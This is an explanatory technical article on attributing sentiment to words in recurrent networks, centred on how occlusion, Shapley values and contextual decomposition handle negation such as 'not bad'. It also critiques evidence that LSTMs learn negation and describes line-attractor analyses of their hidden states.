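Other methods besides LRP have this difficulty. Suppose a network gives the following scores, where positive numbers mean positive sentiment and an empty text scores zero. The numbers are invented.

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not good" | −1.5 |

The scores of the separate words add up to 1.5, but the phrase scores −1.5, so the combination contributes −3. This is the interaction, and it belongs to neither word alone. Any method that gives scores only to words has to include the interaction in the score of one or more words.

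Occlusion includes the full interaction between "not" and "good" in both words' scores. Removing "not" changes the score from −1.5 to 2, so "not" gets −3.5. Removing "good" changes it from −1.5 to −0.5, so "good" gets −1 and looks like a negative word. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same effect with "not interesting", where occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score because the text becomes less negative without it.

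Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the interaction instead. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, explain why one might want them for text. In "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", the word "not" has almost no sentiment on its own but matters a great deal in context, so its score should depend on the words around it. The Shapley value of a word is the average change it makes when the words join the text one at a time, taken over all possible orders. With two words there are only two orders:

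```
"not":    average of −0.5 (added first) and −3.5 (added second) = −2
"good":   average of  2   (added first) and −1   (added second) =  0.5
```

Each word gets its own score plus half of the interaction. "Good" ends up with a quarter of its original score, which would also turn negative if the interaction were more than twice as large as that original score.

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
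|---|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Occlusion | −3.5 | −1 | −4.5 |
| Shapley value | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

These rows are all correct, because the methods measure different things. "Good" is positive on its own, but deleting it while keeping "not" would make the text less negative. It therefore makes little sense to ask which method gives the real contribution of "good".

Shapley values have the advantage of adding up to the phrase's score. But a bag-of-words model with weights of −2 for "not" and 0.5 for "good" would have the same Shapley values and the same total, without any interaction between the words. Kakati and Puhan (2026) make a related point in *MambaLIFT*, where they explain an image classifier with a method that also splits the joint term of a two-factor product in half. They warn that adding up exactly does not establish that the scores are causally valid.

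The problem is worse when two words cancel each other out. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, trained a network on two features that each raise the output alone but cancel each other when both are present. Integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, gave the same scores to an input with both features as to an input with neither. The equivalent for negation would be a network that scores "never" and "fails" at −1 each and "never fails" at 0. Each word in the phrase would have a Shapley value of zero, so the network would appear to have ignored both words even though it had handled the negation correctly.

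### From scores to an operation

One remedy is to score the pair as well as the words. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, argue that negation should appear as an interaction between the negator and the word it modifies, and that a network without a detectable one needs fixing. If F is the network's score and T is some set of other words in the text, the interaction is:

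```
F(T with "not" and "good") − F(T with "not") − F(T with "good") + F(T)
```

When T is empty, this gives the −3 of the invented example. For longer texts, Dhamdhere and colleagues average it over different choices of T. The result separates the joint effect from the word scores. But it is only one number for one pair, and a stored pair could produce it as easily as an operator could.

Comparing word scores across many phrases makes them more useful. In a two-word phrase, the occlusion score of "not" is the score of "not w" minus the score of w, which is the change that negation causes. If negation reversed the score of w, this change would be larger for "excellent" than for "decent". If it shifted the score by a fixed amount, the change would be the same for both.

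A set of such scores could therefore show which rule best describes the network's behaviour, which a single heat map cannot. But the comparison uses only the network's outputs, so it has the same weakness as other behavioural tests.

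## How does contextual decomposition separate a phrase from its context?

Contextual decomposition (CD), which Murdoch and colleagues introduced for LSTMs, runs the trained network on the complete text and splits every internal state into a part due to a chosen phrase and a part that involves anything else. It uses the network's gates and memory, whereas occlusion and Shapley values can treat the network as a black box. CD requires no extra training and no texts with words blanked out.

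### Two parts of every state

The user picks a phrase, which can be one word or several consecutive words. CD then writes the LSTM's hidden state h and cell state c as sums:

```
h_t = β_t  + γ_t        hidden state
c_t = βᶜ_t + γᶜ_t       cell state
```

β holds what comes from the phrase alone, and γ holds everything that involves other words at least in part. A joint effect of the phrase and another word therefore belongs to γ. All four vectors start at zero, and CD updates them each time the network reads a word.

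Separating a phrase's contribution from its context's is difficult because the LSTM applies nonlinear functions, σ and tanh, to sums of inputs and then multiplies the results together. Contextual decomposition (CD) divides each function's output into shares, multiplies out the products of these shares, and sorts the resulting terms between the phrase and its context.

### Dividing the output of tanh

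Suppose tanh receives the sum of several terms. Murdoch and colleagues look for shares L that add up to the output:

```
tanh(y1 + … + yN) = L(y1) + … + L(yN)
```

They call this step linearisation. One way to get such shares is to add the terms one at a time and credit each with the change it causes, but the result depends on the order. An earlier method by Murdoch and Szlam used a fixed order. The terms inside an LSTM gate have no natural order, so CD takes the average over all orders. This is the Shapley value again, with the terms inside one unit in place of the words of a text. For two terms it is:

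```
L(y1) = ½ [ tanh(y1) − tanh(0) ] + ½ [ tanh(y1 + y2) − tanh(y2) ]
```

With y1 = 1 and y2 = −2, the output to be divided is tanh(−1), about −0.762:

| Order | Share of y1 | Share of y2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 added first | 0.762 | −1.523 | −0.762 |
| y2 added first | 0.202 | −0.964 | −0.762 |
| Average, used by CD | 0.482 | −1.244 | −0.762 |

The shares add up exactly, apart from rounding. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) calls the linearised form "necessarily approximate", which is a fair description of the individual shares but not of their total. The word "linearisation" can also mislead, because the function L is still nonlinear, as Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) point out in *Analysing Neural Language Models*.

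A term's share also depends on the other terms. If y2 were zero, y1 would get 0.762 instead of 0.482. So when one term comes from the phrase and the other from the rest of the text, the phrase's share changes with its context, even though it is described as "due to the phrase alone."

The function σ needs one extra decision, because σ(0) is ½ and not zero. The changes from adding the terms one by one therefore add up to ½ less than the gate's value. Murdoch's code, of which INK Lab @ USC's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020) contains a copy, gives the missing ½ to the bias. It always adds the bias first and then averages over the two orders of the remaining terms. If p is the term from the phrase, r the term from the rest and b the bias, the shares are:

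```
L(p) = ½ [ σ(p + b) − σ(b) ] + ½ [ σ(p + r + b) − σ(r + b) ]
L(r) = ½ [ σ(r + b) − σ(b) ] + ½ [ σ(p + r + b) − σ(p + b) ]
L(b) = σ(b)
```

The same three formulas work for the candidate update g, with tanh in place of σ.

### One time step

Take a step at which the current word x_t lies inside the phrase. The previous hidden state is β_{t−1} + γ_{t−1}, so the input gate has four inputs, and each gets a share:

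```
i_t = L(W_i x_t) + L(V_i β_{t−1}) + L(V_i γ_{t−1}) + L(b_i)
```

The forget gate f and the candidate g divide in the same way. The current word and β both belong to the phrase, so the four shares reduce to three groups, here labelled P for phrase, R for rest and B for bias:

```
i_P = L(W_i x_t) + L(V_i β_{t−1})
i_R = L(V_i γ_{t−1})
i_B = L(b_i)
```

Murdoch's code adds W_i x_t to V_i β_{t−1} before computing any shares, which leaves the three terms p, r and b of the formulas above instead of four. Jumelet and colleagues do the same. The shares can differ slightly from those of the four-term version, but the rest of the procedure is identical.

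The new cell state is f ⊙ c_{t−1} + i ⊙ g. Writing each factor as a sum of its groups and multiplying out gives six products for the forget gate, which meets the two parts of the old memory, and nine for the input gate. A product goes to the phrase if both factors come from the phrase, or if one does and the other is a bias. For the input gate and the candidate, this gives:

| | g_P | g_R | g_B |
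|---|---|---|---|
| i_P | phrase | rest | phrase |
| i_R | rest | rest | rest |
| i_B | phrase | rest | rest |

Of the fifteen products, five go to the phrase. The complete update is:

```
βᶜ_t = (f_P + f_B) ⊙ βᶜ_{t−1} + i_P ⊙ (g_P + g_B) + i_B ⊙ g_P
γᶜ_t = c_t − βᶜ_t
β_t  = o_t ⊙ L(βᶜ_t)
γ_t  = o_t ⊙ L(γᶜ_t)
```

In the last two lines, L is the two-term rule for tanh from the worked example. CD leaves the output gate o_t undivided and multiplies both parts by the gate's ordinary value, computed from the whole text so far.

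When the current word lies outside the phrase, its share moves to the other group:

```
i_P = L(V_i β_{t−1})
i_R = L(W_i x_t) + L(V_i γ_{t−1})
```

The same change applies to f and g, and the update is otherwise the same. (Anyone working from the general formula in the appendix of Murdoch and colleagues' paper should know that it has this condition the wrong way round in the line for the forget gate's γ part. The main text is correct.)

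β and βᶜ stay at zero until the phrase begins, because a term of zero always gets a share of zero. They keep changing after the phrase ends, because the network continues to retain or discard what the phrase left in memory. But if a later word closes the forget gate, CD assigns that word's effect to γ. In Wang and colleagues' two-unit network, for example, "good" erased most of the positive component from "not". If the chosen phrase were "not", CD would count the erasure towards γ, and the score of "not" would keep the positive component. If the phrase were "not good", CD would count the erasure towards β.

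### From β to a phrase score

The output layer, with weight matrix W, is linear, so the split of the final hidden state h_T carries over to the logits without any further rule:

```
logits = W β_T + W γ_T + output bias
```

The phrase's score is W β_T, which has one number for each class. For a network with two classes, Murdoch and colleagues subtract the negative-class score from the positive-class score. The difference works like a coefficient in logistic regression, so a difference of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of "positive" (e^0.7 ≈ 2).

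Anyone implementing the method can use the formula to check their code, since W β_T and W γ_T must add up to the logits minus the output bias. This catches algebra mistakes but not a product assigned to the wrong side, which leaves the total unchanged.

Contextual decomposition (CD) needs a separate pass through the network for each phrase. Scoring every word in a text of T words therefore takes T passes, as Arras and colleagues note, which makes CD slower than layer-wise relevance propagation.

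A phrase's CD score can differ from the network's output for the phrase alone. *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing* (Murdoch, 2019) compares CD with a "build-up" method that keeps only the chosen part of an input and sets the rest to a reference value such as zero. In an image network, the two methods gave similar activations in the early layers but different ones in later layers. In an LSTM, the context affects β through the shares and the output gate, so "good" can have different scores in different reviews.

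### Why word scores do not add up to the phrase score

An invented example shows where the joint effect of two words goes. Suppose the text is "not bad" and the network is reading "bad". For one entry of the memory, the input gate and the candidate divide as follows:

| | Share from "not" | Share from "bad" | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Candidate | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.7 |

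"Bad" proposes a large negative update, and "not" has partly closed the gate. The network adds 0.2 × −0.7 = −0.14 to this entry. Leaving aside what was already in memory, the amount that CD credits to the phrase depends on which phrase the user chose:

| Chosen phrase | Products credited to it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.04 + 0.05 | 0.01 |
| "bad" | −0.08 − 0.40 | −0.48 |
| "not bad" | all of them | −0.14 |

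The separate values for "not" and "bad" add up to −0.47, while the phrase "not bad" gets −0.14. The difference of 0.33 comes from the two products that combine a term from each word. The effect of "not" on the gate multiplied by the update from "bad" accounts for −0.4 × −0.8 = 0.32 of it. Both products go to β when the chosen phrase is "not bad", but to γ when it is either word alone.

CD can therefore register a gate closing as a positive joint effect, which layer-wise relevance propagation cannot do.

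CD handles joint effects inside tanh and σ differently. In the earlier example, tanh(1) and tanh(−2) add up to −0.202, but tanh of their sum, tanh(−1), is −0.762. The joint effect is −0.559, and averaging over the two orders gives half of it to each term. If the two terms came from two different words, each word's share would include half of the joint effect, and none of it would be counted separately as an effect of the combination.

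This matters because an LSTM can also negate a word by flipping the candidate's sign inside the tanh. If a network negated only this way, the word scores in a two-word text would already include the change. The phrase score would be right, but the difference between it and the sum of the word scores could be close to zero.

### The negation interaction

Murdoch and colleagues use this difference to measure negation:

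```
interaction = score(whole phrase) − score(negator) − score(negated part)
```

In "not a bad film", the negator is "not" and the negated part is "a bad film". The formula resembles Dhamdhere and colleagues' measure of the interaction between two words, but theirs compares the network's outputs for texts with and without each word. Here all three scores come from the same text, and only the phrase being scored changes.

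These invented scores show what a network that handles both directions might produce:

| Phrase | Negator | Negated part | Whole phrase | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | −0.4 | 1.8 | −1.2 | −2.6 |
| "not bad" | −0.3 | −1.9 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

"Not" has slightly different scores in the two rows because its shares depend on the word after it. It is mildly negative in both, but the interactions have opposite signs. In a bag-of-words model, both interactions would be zero.

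Murdoch and colleagues compare the interaction to an n-gram feature, the weight that a linear classifier gives to a particular sequence of words. A classifier that already had weights for "not" and "bad" would need an additional weight of 2.3 for "not bad". The interaction measures how much combining the words changes the score, so it can be positive even when the phrase's score is negative. If "not bad" had scored −0.6, for example, the interaction would have been 1.6, though a network might still have labelled the phrase negative.

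With longer phrases, the result depends on how the user divides them. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) gives the example "not very good", in which "very" strengthens "good" and "not" then negates "very good". Subtracting the score of "very good" as a unit from the phrase's score isolates the effect of "not", whereas subtracting three separate word scores would mix negation with intensification.

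Singh and colleagues also use "interaction" for a slightly different quantity. They subtract only the original phrase's score from the score of the phrase with a word added, so the result includes the added word's own score. Adding "not" to "good" in the table would then give −3.0 instead of −2.6. The difference is small when the negator is nearly neutral, but a network that treated "not" only as a negative word would also get a negative value for "not good" by this measure.

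### Choices that the theory does not settle

β and γ must add up to the state, but many ways of splitting the state meet that requirement. For instance, Murdoch and colleagues found that dividing the output gate like the forget gate did not improve their results, so they left it whole. Jumelet and colleagues divide it. If the gate is left whole, any effect "not" has on it while the network reads "bad" is counted in the score of "bad", and the interaction can miss part of the negation.

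Murdoch and colleagues put the bias first in every order partly because they saw better results that way. Jumelet and colleagues object that this gives the biases too much credit, because their shares no longer depend on the size of the other terms. They average over all orders instead.

The choice can make a large difference. Jumelet and colleagues applied CD to an LSTM language model, which predicts the next word, and tested whether it preferred the verb form that agreed with the subject. They based the prediction on the subject's part of the state and left out every product that involved a bias. For simple sentences with a singular subject, accuracy was 7.7% with the bias first and 69.7% with all orders. Their main conclusion, that the network treats the singular as its default, held under both rules.

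The product of two biases, i_B ⊙ g_B, involves no word. Murdoch and colleagues' paper assigns it to γ, while the code assigns it to the phrase whenever the current word is inside the phrase. This difference can change a single word's score, but it should mostly cancel out of the negation interaction, because the whole phrase and its parts receive the same products.

When Singh and colleagues extended CD to image networks, they changed its rules because a direct extension of the original ones had performed poorly on deep networks. They divide a bias between the phrase and the rest in proportion to the sizes of their contributions. For the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, they calculate the phrase's output as if the rest were absent and give the remainder to γ. In the earlier tanh example, the same rule would give 0.762 to the phrase and −1.523 to the rest,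 and the phrase's share would no longer depend on the rest.

For negation, the most important choice is how to assign the products that mix the phrase with other words. Jumelet and colleagues credit such a product to the phrase if the phrase supplies the signal and the other words supply only the gate. Their reason comes from subject-verb agreement. The subject determines whether the verb should be singular or plural, but the words in between determine when the network needs that information, and the original rule would discard that information.

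In the invented "not bad" example, this rule would change the contribution of "bad" from −0.48 to −0.16 and that of "not" from 0.01 to 0.02. The two would then add up to −0.14, which is the contribution of the phrase, so the interaction would be zero. The network and its gates would not change, and "not" would still reduce how much "bad" adds to memory.

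## Does contextual decomposition prove that an LSTM learned negation?

Murdoch and colleagues based their claim of a negation mechanism on how far the contextual decomposition (CD) score of a negated phrase differs from the scores of its parts. Their results are good evidence that this difference is real in their LSTM and that the phrase's score isn't just the sum of its parts' scores. But the phrases came from the training data, and a network without a negation mechanism can produce differences with the same signs, so the results don't establish that the network learned a general operation.

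### The negation experiment

The network has 168 hidden units and classifies text as positive or negative. Its accuracy on SST was 87.2%, four points higher than that of a bag-of-words model.

Murdoch and colleagues searched for negated phrases in the SST training set, where a parse tree divides every phrase into two parts. They took phrases of fewer than ten words in which the first part had a negator among its first two words and the second part was positive or negative. Because the labels are noisy, they also accepted phrases that were positive or negative as a whole and whose second part contained a positive or negative phrase. The search used eleven negators: "not", "n't", "lacks", "nobody", "nor", "nothing", "neither", "never", "none", "nowhere" and "remotely". "Remotely" is an odd choice because it usually accompanies a negator, as in "not remotely funny".

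The direction of each negation came from the human label of the whole phrase. "Isn't a bad film" counted as a negated negative because people rated it positive, and "isn't very interesting" counted as a negated positive because people rated it negative. A phrase with a neutral label has no direction under this rule, so the experiment probably left out many phrases like "not bad", which people tend to rate near the middle of the scale.

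They computed each phrase's negation interaction from its CD scores, then plotted both directions of negation alongside the interactions of all phrases of fewer than five words. The two directions separated clearly, and both lay towards the outer edges of the overall distribution.

The paper presents this result only as a plot, without giving the average interaction, the number of phrases or a measure of overlap. It does report a separation score of 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1, but for a different experiment. That experiment compared positive and negative passages that each made up between one third and two thirds of a review with the opposite label.

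Murdoch and colleagues also computed interactions with leave-one-out, their name for occlusion. The interactions for the two directions overlapped noticeably around zero, which they interpret as a high rate of false negatives, or negations that leave-one-out failed to detect. This assumes the network did negate those phrases. If the negator sometimes had no effect on the network's output, an interaction near zero would be correct.

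The same formula also measures different things under the two methods. Occlusion counts the joint effect in the score of each part as well as in the score of the phrase, so subtracting the parts' scores from the phrase's score leaves the joint effect with its sign reversed. This reversal would not, however, cause an overlap near zero.

### "Used to be my favorite" and the neighbours of "not bad"

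Two sets of examples accompany the plot, one of them from the LSTM that Murdoch and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", CD gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. The four other attribution methods they tried rated "favorite" as neutral or negative, although it is among the most positive 7% of words in a linear classifier. The results for "not worth the time" were similar.

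These examples show that CD can find a positive word inside a negative phrase. They provide little evidence about negation, because a strongly negative "used to be" could outweigh a positive "my favorite" by simple addition, as the negative-word account predicts.

The other examples are more informative. Murdoch and colleagues averaged the vector β over all occurrences of each word or combination in the training and validation data, then looked for combinations with similar averages. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" were "never dull", "n't drag", "never fails", "without sham" and "without missing". Those of "very funny" included "very good" and "surprisingly sweet".

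So the vectors seem to distinguish negated negatives from strengthened positives, although both are favourable. They also group different negators together, including "without", which was not on the list of eleven. This counts somewhat against the idea that the network only stored unrelated pairs. However, Murdoch and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal, and the combinations all occur in the training data or in the data used to decide when to stop training.

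### The phrases came from the training set

Testing on training phrases means that the network may have memorised them. How serious this is depends on whether the network learned only from the labels of whole sentences or also from SST's labels for phrases. Suppose training included the labels "negative" for "a bad film" and "positive" for "isn't a bad film". A network that fits both labels, by whatever means, will usually have a positive interaction:

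```
score("isn't a bad film") − score("isn't") − score("a bad film")
   =  1.0 − (−0.3) − (−1.5)  =  2.8        (invented scores)
```

The experiment would then mostly confirm that the network had learned its training labels and that CD scores reflect its outputs.

Neither the paper nor the thesis in which Murdoch repeats the experiment states whether training used phrase labels. Several details suggest that it did:

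- The size of the network follows Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), who trained their LSTMs on labelled phrases in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*.
- Murdoch's code, in the copy from INK Lab @ USC, builds its vocabulary from the labelled phrases "so inputs are right". A trained network needs the same numbering of words that it had in training, so this step makes sense if the training data contained the phrases.
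- An LSTM that Jin and colleagues deliberately trained without phrase labels reached only 82% on SST. The LSTM of Tai and colleagues, which had them, averaged 84.9%. An accuracy of 87.2% is closer to the second figure, though other details of training could also explain it.

On the other hand, Murdoch says the SST task for an earlier LSTM, which reached 87.3%, was to classify sentences. It is unclear whether the network was trained on phrase labels. Even if it wasn't, it read every tested phrase during training as part of a labelled sentence, so the experiment cannot rule out stored pairs.

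Training on labelled phrases is not enough to make a network handle new negated negatives. The bidirectional LSTM in the 2019 study by Arras and colleagues labelled nearly all such phrases negative, although it had also learned from labelled phrases, according to *LRP for LSTM*, a software repository that includes the network. Murdoch and colleagues used a different network and very different phrases. They took phrases from the training set that people had already rated positive, whereas Arras and colleagues combined negators and negative words automatically. A network that relied on familiar combinations could therefore classify the phrases from the training set correctly but misclassify the automatically generated ones.

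### Saturation can look like negation

An interaction also need not come from either a stored pair or an operator. Suppose "not" and "bad" are both simply negative, with a weight of −1 each, and the network's score is tanh of the sum. Because tanh levels off near −1, the second negative word has less effect than the first. This is called saturation:

```
score("not") = score("bad") = tanh(−1) = −0.762
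score("not bad")            = tanh(−2) = −0.964
interaction                 = −0.964 + 0.762 + 0.762 = +0.56
```

The interaction is positive, as it would be for a working negation, but "not bad" scores lower than "bad". With a more negative weight for "not", saturation can reproduce the signs for both directions. Here the weights are −2 for "not", +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad":

| Text | Sum of weights | Score | Interaction |
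|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −2 | −0.964 | |
| "good" | 1 | 0.762 | |
| "bad" | −1 | −0.762 | |
| "not good" | −1 | −0.762 | −0.56 |
| "not bad" | −3 | −0.995 | +0.73 |

A plot of these interactions would separate negated positive phrases from negated negative ones, even though the network treats "not" only as a very negative word and gets "not bad" very wrong.

The scores in the table are for each text on its own, while CD takes all its scores from one text, which can change the interaction. If the whole text is "not bad" and each word has a weight of −1, CD's averaging rule gives each word half of −0.964, and the interaction is zero. But if the other words in the review add +2 to the same sum, the rule gives −0.762 for each word and −0.964 for the phrase, so the interaction is again +0.56. CD therefore reduces the problem in some contexts but does not remove it.

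Murdoch and colleagues' comparison with all other interactions only partly addresses the saturation explanation. Saturation should affect any phrase with two strong sentiment words, so if it were the whole explanation, negated phrases should not stand out from other phrases with equally strong parts. However, the comparison phrases had at most four words, and most phrases that short probably contain one sentiment word or none. They have little to saturate, so their interactions would be small in any case. The negated phrases could also be longer, up to nine words.

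There is a simple way to tell the two explanations apart. The score of "not bad" is the sum of its two parts and the interaction, so it is higher than the score of "bad" only under this condition:

```
interaction > −score("not")
```

In the example with equal weights, the interaction is 0.56 and −score("not") is 0.762, so the condition fails. The condition would be easy to check for the real network if we had the score of "not", but the plot shows only the interactions. If "not" is nearly neutral in that network, even a modest positive interaction would mean that "not" makes "bad" less negative.

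Negators are not always neutral, though. For a similar LSTM with 86.2% accuracy on SST, Singh and colleagues listed "nowhere", "grotesque" and "sleep" as the three most negative single words. This is only one negator in another network, scored with a revised version of CD, so we can't infer from it how negative "not" was, but it makes saturation a realistic concern for some of the eleven negators.

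A better control would pair each negated phrase with a phrase that has no negator but whose parts have about the same CD scores, such as two negative adjectives. If saturation alone produced the interactions, the two phrases in each pair should have about equal interactions. To test for memorised word pairs as well, researchers could remove every training sentence in which a negator precedes certain words, such as "dull", but keep those words in other sentences. A retrained network that still scored "not dull" well above "dull" could not have memorised the pair.

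### How reliable are the scores?

All of this assumes that CD measures contributions correctly. Murdoch and colleagues checked its word scores against the weights of a bag-of-words classifier. On SST the correlation was 0.76, slightly better than 0.72 for integrated gradients, the next best method. On Yelp it was 0.52, slightly worse than 0.56 for an earlier method by Murdoch and Szlam. Arras and colleagues object that a bag of words ignores order and context, which an LSTM can use. This objection is especially relevant to negation because a faithful score for "not" might have to differ from any fixed weight.

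They therefore designed an arithmetic task in which the correct contributions are known. An LSTM with a single hidden unit reads a sequence of numbers, two of which are marked by their position in the input vector, and has to add those two or subtract the second from the first. Its output is linear, so the right score for each marked number is the number itself, with a minus sign for the second one in subtraction. Arras and colleagues trained 50 networks for each task, all of them with almost no error, and compared the scores with the marked numbers:

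| Task and method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of scores on the two marked numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, CD | 99.997% | 99.997% | 99.9% |
| Subtraction, CD | −25.9% | −50.0% | 49.4% |
| Subtraction, relevance propagation | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |

For subtraction, the correlations should have been close to +100% and −100%, but CD's average for the first number had the wrong sign. The standard deviations across networks were 39 and 29 points, so CD must have worked much better on some networks than on others.

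Unlike addition, subtraction depends on the order of the numbers. The network has to use its gates to give the second number the opposite effect from the first, which is similar to what it would need for negation. Arras and colleagues suggest that contextual decomposition fails because the gates saturate, which makes it divide the gates' values into shares inaccurately.

CD's treatment of joint effects may also contribute. If the first number changes a gate that acts on the second, CD assigns the product to neither number alone. Arras and colleagues scored the numbers separately, so the product would be missing from both scores. This would be less of a problem for Murdoch and colleagues, who also scored the whole phrase. But this treatment does not easily explain why about half of the total score went to numbers that have no effect on the answer.

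CD did much better at finding influential words in real reviews. In the deletion experiment on SST, it scored 92% and relevance propagation 97%, with occlusion set at 100%. When Arras and colleagues instead took misclassified sentences and deleted the words that counted most against the correct label, CD scored 36% and relevance propagation 49%. Deletion doesn't test how a method divides the credit between "not" and "bad", so good results on it don't make up for CD's failure on subtraction.

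Jin and colleagues raise another problem, which concerns the interaction itself. For an interaction to measure what a combination adds, each part's score should not depend on the other part. In CD it does, because the shares CD assigns inside tanh and σ change with the context. The score of "bad" that Murdoch and colleagues subtracted may therefore already include part of the negation.

Jin and colleagues compared several methods' scores for SST phrases with human ratings of the same phrases. CD's scores had a correlation of 0.473 with the ratings, while the LSTM's own output, when given each phrase as a complete text, had a correlation of 0.559. The LSTM had not been trained on phrase labels, so it could not have memorised the ratings.

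A method whose scores match human ratings better does not necessarily describe the network better. If the LSTM wrongly treats "not bad" as negative, a faithful score should be negative too. Feeding in the phrase alone can also mislead. Jin and colleagues trained another LSTM on the original data plus single words with reversed labels. Its accuracy was unchanged, but its outputs for single words had a correlation of −0.38 with the weights of a linear classifier, and its outputs for phrases had a correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. The network had learned to treat isolated words differently from words in a sentence. Ordinary networks might have a milder version of this problem with short inputs like "not bad", which look unlike the sentences they were trained on.

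### Later versions of the method

The successors to CD address two separate difficulties: choosing which phrases to score, and making the scores independent of context.

Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), by Singh and colleagues, chooses the phrases automatically. It scores every word, selects the highest-scoring ones, and forms candidate phrases by adding one neighbouring word to each. It ranks the candidates by how much the added word changes the score, selects again, and repeats this until it has covered the sentence. The result is a tree of phrases that shows where the sentiment changes.

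One such tree shows why the LSTM misclassified a sentence containing negation. The LSTM correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative, but it gave the negative phrase too little weight when the two were joined, so it labelled the whole sentence positive. A test of the final label alone might have counted this as a failure of negation.

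However, ACD does not provide a new test of the negation claim. In a study, 11 participants used explanations to guess which of two networks was more accurate. For SST, they did better than chance only with ACD and CD, and their results with these two methods did not differ significantly. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) states that CD "properly captures negation interactions", but cites the original 2018 experiment for this.

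To make scores less dependent on context, Jin and colleagues replace the words around a phrase with alternatives and average the results. A language model trained on the same reviews supplies the alternatives. In their main experiments, they sampled 20 contexts for each phrase and replaced the ten words nearest to it. They apply this idea in two ways. Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) changes the way CD divides the output of an activation function σ. Sampling and occlusion (SOC) needs only the network's outputs:

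```
SCD:   β′ = average over samples of [ σ(h) − σ(h − β) ]

SOC:   score(p) = average over samples of
                  [ s(sampled context with p) − s(sampled context with p blanked out) ]
```

In SCD, β is the phrase's contribution to the input of the activation function, h is the total input in a sampled text, and β′ is the phrase's share of the output. In SOC, p is the phrase and s is the network's score. When either method scores "bad" in "not bad", it usually replaces the "not", so "not" no longer affects that score.

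Both methods matched the human ratings of phrases better than CD did on the LSTM:

| Method | Correlation with human ratings of phrases |
|---|---|
| ACD | 0.186 |
| CD | 0.473 |
| Occlusion | 0.490 |
| Phrase given to the LSTM alone | 0.559 |
| SOC | 0.565 |
| SCD | 0.566 |

SCD and SOC did only slightly better here than feeding in the phrase alone, but they were much more robust on the network with reversed word labels, where their correlations with the human ratings stayed above 0.55. ACD did far worse than the original CD, apparently because the rules that Singh and colleagues revised for image networks do not suit this LSTM.

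These correlations cover all phrases in the treebank, most of which contain no negator. Jin and colleagues don't report results for negated phrases separately or repeat the comparison between negated positives and negated negatives. SCD and SOC would be good for both, but they would still need a control for saturation. In the example where "not" and "bad" each have a weight of −1, SCD and SOC would give an interaction of about +0.56 if the sampled contexts were neutral, whereas CD would give zero for the two-word text.

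## What changes inside the network after it reads "not"?

Contextual decomposition divides a hidden state between phrases but doesn't describe where the network keeps the information that it has just read "not". Niru Maheswaranathan, David Sussillo and colleagues investigated this in two studies of networks trained mainly on Yelp reviews. One explains how the networks keep a running score, and the other how "not" changes what later words add to it.

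### A line that stores the running score

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) recorded the hidden states of a trained LSTM as it read 1,000 Yelp reviews. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in these states. The states of an untrained LSTM varied in many more directions.

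They then looked for fixed points, which are states that hardly change when the network receives no input. If F is the network's update rule, a fixed point h* satisfies:

```
h* ≈ F(h*, 0)
```

A numerical search from many starting states found about 500 of them, lying along a nearly one-dimensional curve. The curve runs in the direction the output layer uses to compute the logit, so a state's position along it determines the prediction, with positive reviews towards one end and negative towards the other.

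Such a curve is called a line attractor if nearby states move towards it and then stay there. It can store a single number, here the running sentiment score. "Delicious" pushes the state towards the positive end and "horrible" towards the negative end, while a neutral word hardly moves it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues estimated that a push along the line fades with a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, so about 84% of it would remain after 175 words, the average length of a review. Most other changes to the hidden state fade much faster.

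They found the same structure in GRUs and in networks trained on SST and on IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) extended the result to tasks with more categories. In those tasks the network needs more than one running score, so the line becomes a surface of higher dimension.

### Why the line alone amounts to counting words

Close to a fixed point, the network behaves approximately like a linear system, in which the effects of separate words add up. Because pushes along the line hardly fade, it makes little difference when a word occurs:

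```
position on the line ≈ start + a(word 1) + a(word 2) + … + a(word n)
```

Here a(word) is how far a word pushes the state along the line. Positive and negative words had similar effects at all the fixed points, so a(word) depends little on the score so far. A bag-of-words model has the same formula, so the line alone cannot explain how "not" changes the effect of "bad".

Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that in nearly all cases the networks were mainly counting positive and negative words. They suspected that an additional mechanism handled phrases like "not bad", because the gated networks were slightly more accurate than a bag-of-words model. The advantage was clearest on Yelp, where the LSTM reached 95.05% accuracy and the bag-of-words model 93.37%. The LSTM was only 0.35 points ahead on SST, and it was 1.6 points behind on IMDB. Yelp was therefore the best of the three datasets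 for studying what else the networks had learned.

### A toy language with a known negator

In their 2020 study, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo began with an artificial language in which they could define exactly what a negator does:

| Toy word | English counterpart | Effect on the running score |
|---|---|---|
| Five valence words | "awful", "bad", "the", "good", "awesome" | Add −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 |
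| Intensifier | "extremely" | Doubles the value of the next word |
| Negator | "not" | Reverses the sign of the next four words |

They trained a GRU on random 50-word sequences to predict the correct running total after every word. The trained network scored "good" as +1, "extremely good" as +2 and "not the the good" as −1.

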